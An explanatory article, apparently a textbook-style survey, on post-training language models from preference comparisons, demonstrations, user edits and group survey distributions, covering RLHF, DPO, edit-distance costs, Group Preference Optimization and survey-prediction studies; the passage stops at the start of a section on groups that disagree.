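# Fitting language models to group preferences, demonstrations and user edits

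## Preferences, demonstrations and edits as training signals

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adapt it into a usable assistant in a phase called post-training. For the first chat assistants, this phase relied on feedback from paid workers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the process. Labelers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) still lists both steps among the three main methods of post-training.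 The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

This recipe produces one model for everybody. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* that a model tuned to so many voices suits nobody in particular. Repeating the recipe for a single person is impractical because it needs too much data. By the paper's account, fine-tuning can take on the order of a thousand examples, and RLHF takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But people leave other evidence of what they want, such as the emails they have sent, the changes they make to a model's drafts before sending them, and their answers to surveys.

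### One email, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks an assistant to remind her colleague Sam about a draft he owes her. The assistant writes "Send me the draft please".

A user might see a blunt message beside a softer version, "Could you share the draft when you have a moment?", and click on the blunt one. That click is a preference in the sense used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It shows which of the two messages she preferred, but not by how much or whether she would have sent either.

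A demonstration is a text the user wrote or finished, which serves as an example of what the model should produce. For instance, a user might ignore the assistant and write "Hi Sam, I need the draft by five, thanks" herself. Her message demonstrates a greeting, length, tone and sign-off, but it comes without a counterexample and doesn't show which of those features she cares about and which she typed out of habit.

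She might edit the draft to read "Send the draft today". The draft and her version form an edit pair. The pair ranks two texts, as the click does, and contains her own words, as the demonstration does.

Or she might give no feedback on emails at all, and her company might instead poll its staff on how a request to a colleague should begin. If 60% answer "straight to the point" and 40% answer "with a greeting", those shares are a group preference distribution. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) build such distributions from opinion surveys in *Group Preference Optimization*. They treat each answer option as a possible response and score it by the share of the group that chose it, so the scores for one question sum to 1.

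### What one has to assume

To learn from any of this, one needs a theory that connects what the user did to what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied one that covers most of the ground. They were writing about robots, but the idea carries over to text. Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be a number for how good text $y$ is as an answer to request $x$. Then treat every piece of feedback as a choice from some set of options $\mathcal{C}$, where the person tends to pick options with a high reward:

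$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, r(x,y))}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\kappa\, r(x,y'))}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\kappa = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\kappa$ is large she nearly always picks the best one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model to describe demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

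With two drafts on the screen, the set has two members and everybody can see both. Setting $\kappa = 1$ turns the formula into the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The probability that she prefers the draft with the higher reward is 73% for a reward gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. With no gap, each draft has a 50% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every text's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also puts all texts on one scale, so it cannot represent a person who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

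A comparison is informative only about features on which the options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room. If both of its paths reach the goal, a person's choice between them doesn't show whether she values reaching the goal. Similarly, a choice between two equally polite drafts doesn't show how much the person values politeness.

Learning from a demonstration means treating it as a choice from everything the user could have written, a set nobody sees. This assumption makes a single email very informative, because the email then counts as better than a huge number of alternatives. But Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the hidden set wrongly may lead to inferring the wrong reward. For example, if a user typed a short email with her thumbs on a train, an analyst who assumes she weighed every possible email will conclude that she strongly prefers short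 emails.

An edit can be read in two ways, and much of the later argument about edits depends on which reading a method adopts. On the strong reading, the user could have turned the draft into anything, so her version is the best text available and the edit is as good as a demonstration. On the weak reading, her version is only better than the drashe started from. Jeon and colleagues apply the weak reading to an improved version of a robot's path, treating it as a comparison between the original path and the improved one.

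The survey fits the theory worst. Jeon and colleagues require a rule that maps each option to actual behaviour, but the survey never showed anyone an email, so someone has to decide which emails count as "straight to the point". The theory also interprets choices, whereas the survey reports shares, and very different groups can produce the same share. If 60% of a group prefer one answer, everyone might mildly favour it, each with a reward gap of 0.4, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a 60% chance of choosing it. Or 60% might always choose it and 40% never would. These two groups would want quite different things from an assistant.

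### Supervised fine-tuning

So far the reward only describes the user. To change a model, we need to describe it in compatible terms, and a probability distribution is a convenient way to do so. Given a request $x$, the model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible text $y$. It does this token by token, so the probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities. Say the model gives "Send" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, then "the" 0.5, "draft" 0.4 and "today" 0.05. The probability of "Send the draft today" is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.002$.

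Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of given target texts. With $n$ requests $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens, so each token contributes its own correction, and improbable tokens such as "today" contribute the largest. This loss is the natural choice for demonstrations, but it assumes that the target is a fair sample of what the model should write, including its quirks. It also uses no negative examples. Raising the probability of her email slightly lowers the probability of everything else, but nothing in the loss specifically targets the generic draft she was trying to avoid. Lambert similarly contrasts SFT, which updates the model token by token towards specific text, with preference tuning, which works on whole responses and includes examples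 of what to avoid.

### Reward with a leash

Preference tuning starts from the reward. The obvious plan is to fit a reward function to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model and then train the language model to produce texts with a high reward. Left alone, this goes wrong, because a reward function fitted to a few thousand comparisons is only accurate for texts like the ones people compared. So the standard objective adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this training step:

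$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's texts. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new distribution lies from the old one; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model where the reward function is accurate and stops it from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

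One can solve this problem on paper. Move the reward inside the logarithm and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

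where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It is the old model with every text reweighted by its reward.

To see how $\beta$ affects the best model, suppose there are only two possible emails. The reference model writes the polite one 80% of the time and the blunt one 20% of the time, and the user's reward for the blunt one is higher by 1. With the same rewards, the best model writes the blunt email 40% of the time when $\beta = 1$, 65% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

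In practice, nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token emails. The usual alternative was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples texts, scores them with the reward function and adjusts the model.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, and the methods for demonstrations and edits lean on it heavily. Take the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve it for the reward:

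$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the request. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, so when one substitutes this expression, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains nothing but the model and its reference. Write $y_w$ for the text the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Training the model $\pi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising

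$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It needs no separate reward model, and no sampling during training.

At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the blunt email and halves that of the polite one, so the ratio between them grows fourfold. With $\beta = 1$, the formula now gives the user's choice 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives only 53%, so training keeps increasing this ratio much further. Each pair's weight in the update is large when the model ranks the two texts in the wrong order and close to zero once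 it separates them well. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO loss depends only on the relative shift. If the blunt email falls to half its old probability and the polite one to an eighth, the shift is again four to one and the loss is the same. The preferred text has become less probable, and the lost probability has gone to texts that nobody compared. With a single target text, the SFT loss rises whenever that text becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the text's own probability.

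In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at steering sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. Those models are long out of use, but researchers still use the DPO loss. Shaikh and colleagues train with it in DITTO, their method for learning from fewer than ten demonstrations. They assume that the user's texts are better than anything the model produces, so they can build preference pairs using the model's own samples as the rejected texts.

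### One edit, three uses

An edit naturally provides a preference pair for the same loss. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log of edits contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. Let $y$ be the assistant's draft and $y'$ the user's version. One can run SFT on $y'$, or run DPO with $y'$ preferred over $y$. One can also treat the amount the user changed as a cost $c$, train a second model to predict $c$ for any draft, and use reinforcement learning to lower the predicted $c$, again with a KL penalty.

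SFT treats an edited text as what the user wants, while DPO treats it only as better than the original. This matters when the user stops editing early. If she would like a greeting but doesn't add one, SFT teaches the model to leave greetings out. DPO only trains the model to prefer "Send the draft today" to "Send me the draft please", and she does prefer it.

DPO has an assumption of its own, though. Its derivation needs pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and in the usual set-up both texts come from the reference model, whereas here the user wrote one of them. Misra and colleagues close the gap with what they call a balance equation. Write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. They assume that for every pair of texts

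$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Under this assumption, if the ideal model would write "Send the draft today" three times as often as "Send me the draft please", the user must be three times as likely to change the second into the first as the reverse. The proof that edit pairs then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the expected edit cost as a negative reward, is sound, but the assumption is strong. It covers every pair of texts, and a deployment log will rarely contain enough edits in both directions between the same two emails to check it.

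All three uses rest on a simpler assumption, that edits express taste. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) state it openly in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They assume that a user's edits are driven by a latent preference, something she wants but has not stated, which can be described in words such as "informal" or "bullet points". (Their method, CIPHER, has a language model infer those words and leaves the model's weights unchanged.) But if the user's request never mentioned a deadline, then by adding "today" she supplied a fact that the assistant could not have known. This is an ungrounded edit, and the assistant could not have predicted it from her style. Neither SFT nor DPO separates it from the rest of the edit, so both would make "today" more likely in the response to her next request, whether or not that request is urgent.

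### Counting the edits

To treat edits as a penalty, Gao and colleagues measure them by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Turning "Send me the draft please" into "Send the draft today" takes one deletion ("me") and one substitution ("today" for "please"), so the distance is 2.

A computer finds the minimum by filling in a grid. Each row stands for the first few words of the draft, each column stands for the first few words of the edited version, and each cell holds the distance between the two.

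| | (nothing) | Send | the | draft | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Send | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| me | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| draft | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| please | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (delete a word), the cell to the left plus 1 (insert a word), or the cell above and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ. The bottom right cell is the edit distance.

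A distance of 2 matters more in a five-word email than in a two-page report, so Misra and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the draft, which gives 2/5 = 0.4 for the email. The result can exceed 1, since a user may replace a short draft with a much longer text. Gao and colleagues instead add up the raw distances over all rounds of use and count a language model's tokens rather than words, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

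The number of edits is a crude measure of the user's effort. Adding "not" to a sentence counts as one edit but may have taken ten minutes of checking, while replacing a bulleted list with a paragraph counts as dozens but may have taken one keystroke and a paste.

### Three methods with nearly the same name

The literature on groups has an unlucky collision of names, and two of the methods even share an abbreviation.

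Group Preference Optimization (GPO), by Zhao and colleagues, trains a separate small network to predict how a group of people would answer a question, given a few of the group's answers to other questions. Their definition of a group is broad enough to include a single persona.

Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO) trains one language model for many groups at once. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute the DPO loss for each group and minimise the largest, so that training concentrates on whichever group the model serves worst. Suppose 90% of a company's comparisons come from the sales team, whose loss is 0.3, and 10% from the lawyers, whose loss is 0.9. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss, which is only 0.36 because the lawyers supply so few of the comparisons. Group Robust Preference Optimization focuses on reducing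 the lawyers' loss because it is the largest.

Group Relative Policy Optimization is also abbreviated GRPO, but it has nothing to do with groups of people. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* as a form of reinforcement learning for mathematics that needs fewer computing resources. The "group" is a batch of answers that the model gives to one question, 64 of them in their training run. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right answers end up at +1 and the wrong ones at −1, and training shifts the model towards the right answers. Often the scores involve no human judgement. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the score depends only on whether a program finds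 the answer equivalent to the correct one. Lambert's textbook uses the abbreviation GRPO for this algorithm, so a reader who searches for it to learn about disagreement between groups of people will mostly find work on mathematics.

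## Predicting a group's preferences from a few answers

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small network to predict a new group's preferences from a few answers, using patterns found in groups that have answered many questions. For example, a company's sales, engineering and a dozen other departments might have answered all 500 questions in a staff survey, while its lawyers answered only 15. Fifteen answers are little data for training a language model, but answers to different questions are correlated. If the departments that want blunt emails also tend to want short meetings, the lawyers' view on emails is a clue to their view on meetings.

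### How the predictor learns

The network takes numbers as input rather than text. Zhao and colleagues pair each question with each of its possible answers and run each pair through an ordinary language model, which turns every token into a list of numbers. They average these lists to get the pair's embedding, $x$. They attach to each embedding a number $y$, the share of the group that chose that answer. The question about how an email should begin yields two data points, with $y = 0.6$ for "straight to the point" and $y = 0.4$ for "with a greeting". The embeddings are the same for every group.

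Training repeats one exercise many times:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its data points at random into $m$ context points and a set of targets. The size $m$ is random too, between 10 and 100 in the experiments. All answers to one question go to the same side, since otherwise the network could find a missing share by subtracting the visible ones from 1.
3. Give the network the context points in full, and the targets with a 0 in place of each share.
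4. Adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the true target shares.

With $n$ data points for group $g$, the network's parameters $\theta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; x_{1:m},\; y_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

The network then needs no training for a new group. It takes the group's few answers as context and the unanswered questions as targets, and returns predicted shares that sum to 1 for each question. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network is trained to draw conclusions from a small sample. The network is a six-layer transformer, much smaller than the language model that supplies the embeddings.

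### What the network must ignore

A transformer normally receives positional encodings, extra numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Text needs them because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ only in word order. A group's survey answers have no order, and the prediction shouldn't depend on how they are listed, so Zhao and colleagues leave the positional encodings out. Without them, the network can't use position to match each share to its embedding, so the researchers join each embedding $x$ to its share $y$ and feed in the pair as a single token.

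They also add an attention mask that lets context points draw on each other but lets each target draw only on the context. Without this mask, the predicted answer about greetings would depend on whether the same batch included a question about sign-offs. In a standard transformer, which produces its predictions one after another, an early mistake would also affect every later prediction.

Both choices help modestly. GPO's design scored 0.80 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a standard transformer with positional encodings. Zhao and colleagues also tried letting the targets depend on one another and saw no noticeable improvement.

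Surprisingly, the network did worse when it was given an embedded description of the group along with the group's answers. Adding the description lowered the score on US survey questions from 0.946 to 0.926 with the largest set of training groups, and it also lowered the score with the smaller sets. The researchers guess that a small network lacks the general knowledge needed to use a label like "Hindu" or "college graduate".

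### The alignment score

The alignment score is the average similarity between predicted and actual answer distributions over a set of questions. For example, a question might have four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", which the group chooses in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A uniform predictor would assign 0.25 to each option.

For ordered options, Zhao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much share one has to move, and how many steps along the options, to turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, take running totals of both distributions and add up the gaps:

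| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prediction, running total | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The distance is 0.5. With $N$ options, the largest possible distance is $N-1$, which occurs when everybody sits at one end and the prediction puts everybody at the other. Dividing by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1:

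$$1 - \frac{0.5}{4-1} \approx 0.83$$

($N$ leaves out the option of refusing to answer.)

A score of 0.83 is high for a prediction that contains no information about the group. The uniform prediction can never score below 0.5 on this scale, even when the whole group picks the same extreme option. The interesting differences between methods therefore fall in a narrow band near the top, where a rise from 0.92 to 0.95 removes more than a third of the remaining error.

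Many questions in international surveys have options with no natural order, such as a list of countries. For these questions, Zhao and colleagues use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores order. These scores aren't comparable with the scores for questions whose options are ordered.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The US test used OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew Research Center surveys. It covers 500 contentious multiple-choice questions and 22 demographic groups, including Democrats, atheists and people earning under $30,000. The international test used 14 of the 138 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built from 2,554 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The language models were Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, both now outdated.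 Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with 15 context samples for Alpaca and 20 for Llama2.

The language models predicted poorly on their own. On the US questions, Alpaca scored about the same as a uniform prediction, and Llama2-13B-chat scored lower, perhaps because its safety training pushed it towards the least harmful-sounding option. Putting some of a group's answers into the prompt made the predictions worse, but fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each group improved them.

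On the US questions, GPO scored 7.1% higher on average than the second-best method, In-Context Finetune, which trains the language model itself to predict a group's next answer from the known answers in the prompt. In-Context Finetune also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. On the international questions, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%.

To test GPO on individuals, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys, with 30 answers per person. They gave the network 12 of each person's answers and had it predict the other 18. Because a person picks one option, they measured accuracy here, and GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 topics. Training a separate model for each person took so much computation that they tried it on only one of the 15 surveys.

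These tests are easier than they sound, because only the groups were new to the network. All the groups answered the same questionnaire, and the published algorithm trains on every answer from a training group. Before the network predicts how Hindus answered a question about climate change, it may therefore have learned how 17 other groups answered it. The baselines don't include the much cruder method of averaging those groups' answers and ignoring the 15 answers from Hindus, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of GPO's score comes from adapting to the group. Zhao and colleagues do show a climate question on which the prediction shifts correctly for Hindus and stays balanced for college graduates, which is encouraging but is only one example. The comparison with In-Context Finetune is more reliable, because that method trained on the same groups and questions.

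### From a prediction to a text

GPO only outputs scores, which don't by themselves change the emails the assistant writes. Zhao and colleagues suggest two ways to use them. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes several candidate texts, the predictor scores each for the group, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the predictor has learned from comparisons instead of ratings, it can judge every pair (six pairs for four candidates) and pick the text that wins most often. Alternatively, the predicted score can serve as the reward for training the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both proposals are sensible, but the 2023 experiments tested neither and used only multiple-choice questions.

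In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested GPO on a harder task, predicting which chatbot reply a user had preferred from a few of that user's earlier choices. The data were real users' choices from two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. GPO was right 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

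A language model that judged which reply was better, with no information about the user, was right 52% to 57% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the difference between this baseline and GPO is well within the margin of error. On PRISM, GPO led by 1 to 4 points, but it had also trained on other users' choices from the same dataset, so some of the lead may not come from information about the individual. Predicting which of two long replies a person will like is much harder than predicting survey answers, and Ryan and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by keeping only pairs on which five model judges disagreed strongly. Their own method has a language model describe the user from past choices, then adds the description and a few of those choices to a model judge's prompt. This judge was right at most 62% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 57% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues got their top results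 by combining such prompts with a trained reward model.

*PluralLLM* (2025) trains a predictor like GPO's while keeping each group's answers on its own computer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) then uses such predictors as the reward for training a small language model, Gemma-2B-it, with PPO, treating each country as one group. This training changes the model's output, but the output is only four numbers between 0 and 1, or a ranking such as "B,C,A,D", in reply to a survey question.

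Another weakness of the evaluation is that Srewa and colleagues use the same measure as both the reward and the alignment score. It compares the model's output with the predictor's estimate of a country's answers, so if the predictor is wrong about Nigeria, a model that reproduces the error gets the maximum score.

Researchers can at least elicit opinions as free text. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has a language model answer as an interviewee who hasn't seen the options, then has a model judge assign each reply to an option. The judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but some of the measured error still comes from the judge. The target is also still the share of people who choose each multiple-choice option.

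### Training the language model on surveys

GPO needs some answers from every new group. Survey designers would like predictions before they question anyone, which requires a model that can work from a description of the group. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose, with 3,362 questions and 70,000 answer distributions, each from one US subpopulation.

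Their prompt contains a group label, such as "lives in the South", and a multiple-choice question. The language model assigns a probability to each option letter, and training reduces the KL divergence from the real distribution $p_H$ to the model's distribution $p_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\sum_{a} p_H(a \mid q,g)\, \log \frac{p_H(a \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q,g)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $g$ the group and $a$ an option. The loss is largest when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. If 30% of a group say "very unlikely" and the model gives that option 1%, that option alone adds $0.3 \times \log 30 \approx 1.0$ to the sum. A model therefore can't achieve a low loss by putting all its probability on the most popular answer when many people chose other answers.

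Suh and colleagues tested on OpinionQA, whose survey waves they had kept out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They report Wasserstein distances, so lower is better:

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prediction | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
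| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row estimates the survey's own sampling error, and no method should be expected to do better. According to the paper's table, fine-tuning cut the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for four models, although the paper gives 46% as the top of the range. Fine-tuning closes less than half of the gap between the best prompt and the sampling error for the 70-billion-parameter model on OpinionQA, and about half on the General Social Survey.

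Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups absent from training. SubPOP contains no age groups, but for these groups a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B closed an average of 45% of the gap between prompting and the sampling floor, about as much as for the groups it had trained on. Suh and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned differences between groups or just how Americans in general answer surveys. They put one education level in the prompt and compared the output with the answers of people at another level. The mismatch grew with the distance between the two levels, as it does among real respondents. The model without fine-tuning showed no such pattern.

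More data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from this trend and estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

Judging by their size, these distances seem to be already divided by $N-1$, as in the alignment score. If so, the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B scores about 0.91 on OpinionQA. GPO scored 0.92 to 0.95 there with a much weaker language model. The tests differ in too many ways to show which method is better, but GPO's higher scores make sense because it had some of the group's own answers and had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions.

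### Predicting with no opinion data

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to predict a group's preferences without any survey answers. Their three-stage method relies instead on population statistics and a language model's general knowledge.

The method first divides a country into groups. A language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity to use for the question, in addition to age and gender, and the method lists every combination. It weights each combination by multiplying population shares. If 10% of a country are women over 65 and 40% are Catholic, then Catholic women over 65 get a weight of 4%. This is wrong wherever religion varies with age or gender, but few countries publish the exact figures. The language model then removes combinations it classifies as implausible.

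In the second stage, a language model writes a persona for each group and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. In the third, a language model reads each perspective and gives a probability for each answer. The method averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

On all of GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 131 countries, the method's Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29 across four open models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the models directly, with the country named in the prompt, gave 0.32 to 0.42. The main competing method, Modular Pluralism (2024), averages the outputs of models fine-tuned on texts from different communities. It gave 0.33 to 0.36.

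Most of the benefit on GlobalOpinionQA seems to come from using multiple perspectives. With only one perspective per group, the distance for one model rose from 0.21 to 0.31 in the countries where Wu and colleagues could check individual respondents' records. When they used those records to check the groups separately, the distance rose from 0.27 to 0.38. So the good national figures don't come merely from errors in different groups cancelling out. Using a larger model to write the personas and perspectives made the results slightly worse.

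Wu and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Cao and colleagues, which fine-tunes a model on real opinion distributions. Wu's method did better on three of four models, but I would not give that result much weight. On one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning gave a distance of 0.54, far worse than the 0.39 from asking the same model directly. With one run per method, this looks like a failed training run rather than evidence against training on survey data. Fine-tuning also gave the best result in the whole comparison, a distance of 0.217 on Mistral-7B.

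Weighting all groups equally gave slightly better national estimates overall than weighting them by population, with distances up to 3% lower on GlobalOpinionQA. This is surprising because population weights would, by definition, give the right national figure if every group's estimate were right. Wu and colleagues found that estimates for larger groups tended to be less accurate, so population weights amplified the worst errors.

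Suppose 90% of a country's people belong to a group in which 60% agree with a statement, and the other 10% belong to a group in which 20% agree. The true national figure is 56%. If the method overestimates agreement in the large group at 80%, population weights give 74% and equal weights give 50%, which is closer to the true figure. With accurate estimates, population weights would give the correct 56% and equal weights would give 40%. The result depends on this method's errors, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating equal weighting as a general rule of fairness.

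They also tried giving smaller groups more weight than larger ones, and got almost exactly the same distances as with equal weights, because the two schemes give nearly the same weights. The first scheme weights each group by 1 minus its population share, and there are about 32 groups for each question and country. A group with 10% of the population gets 2.9% of the total weight and a group with 1% gets 3.2%, while equal weighting gives both 3.1%.

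### What a simple rule already predicts

None of these comparisons includes the estimate a pollster would try first, that a group answers like the rest of its country. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned an open language model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 European countries. The model starts from this estimate, taking the national result for a question and predicting how far a given group departs from it.

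The error measure is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. (In the four-option example above, the uniform prediction has an error of 0.20.) On 278 held-out questions, almost all from survey families in the training data, the results were:

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| National result, unchanged | 0.0556 |
| National result plus the group's usual departure from it | 0.0509 |
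| Imam's model | 0.0449 |

The national result is already within six points, so no model can improve on it by much. The statistical rule in the middle row, which uses no language model, accounts for over 40% of the improvement.

In a rare test of current models, Imam also gave the same inputs to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They were about as accurate as the specialised model on 400 distributions from familiar opinion surveys. On new questions, the Claude models had errors of 0.037 and 0.033 with a few examples in the prompt, against 0.047 for the specialised model. Some surveys were conducted after the release of the underlying open model and mostly repeated older questions. On these, simply assuming that each group still differed from the national result by the last known amount gave an error of 0.0405, against 0.0458 for the specialised model.

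Imam founded the company that sells the model and reports only one training run. The paper discloses neither the data sources nor the weights, so nobody can reproduce its figures exactly. But it also reports comparisons unfavourable to the model, which a vendor has little reason to invent. These suggest that someone who has the national result and wants a group's answer to a new question should try prompting a current general-purpose model before training a predictor.

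## Training one model for groups that disagree

Suppose a company has one assistant and two groups of annotators. Asked to choose between answers A and B, 70% of the annotators prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.1. If the company pools all the comparisons, A wins

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

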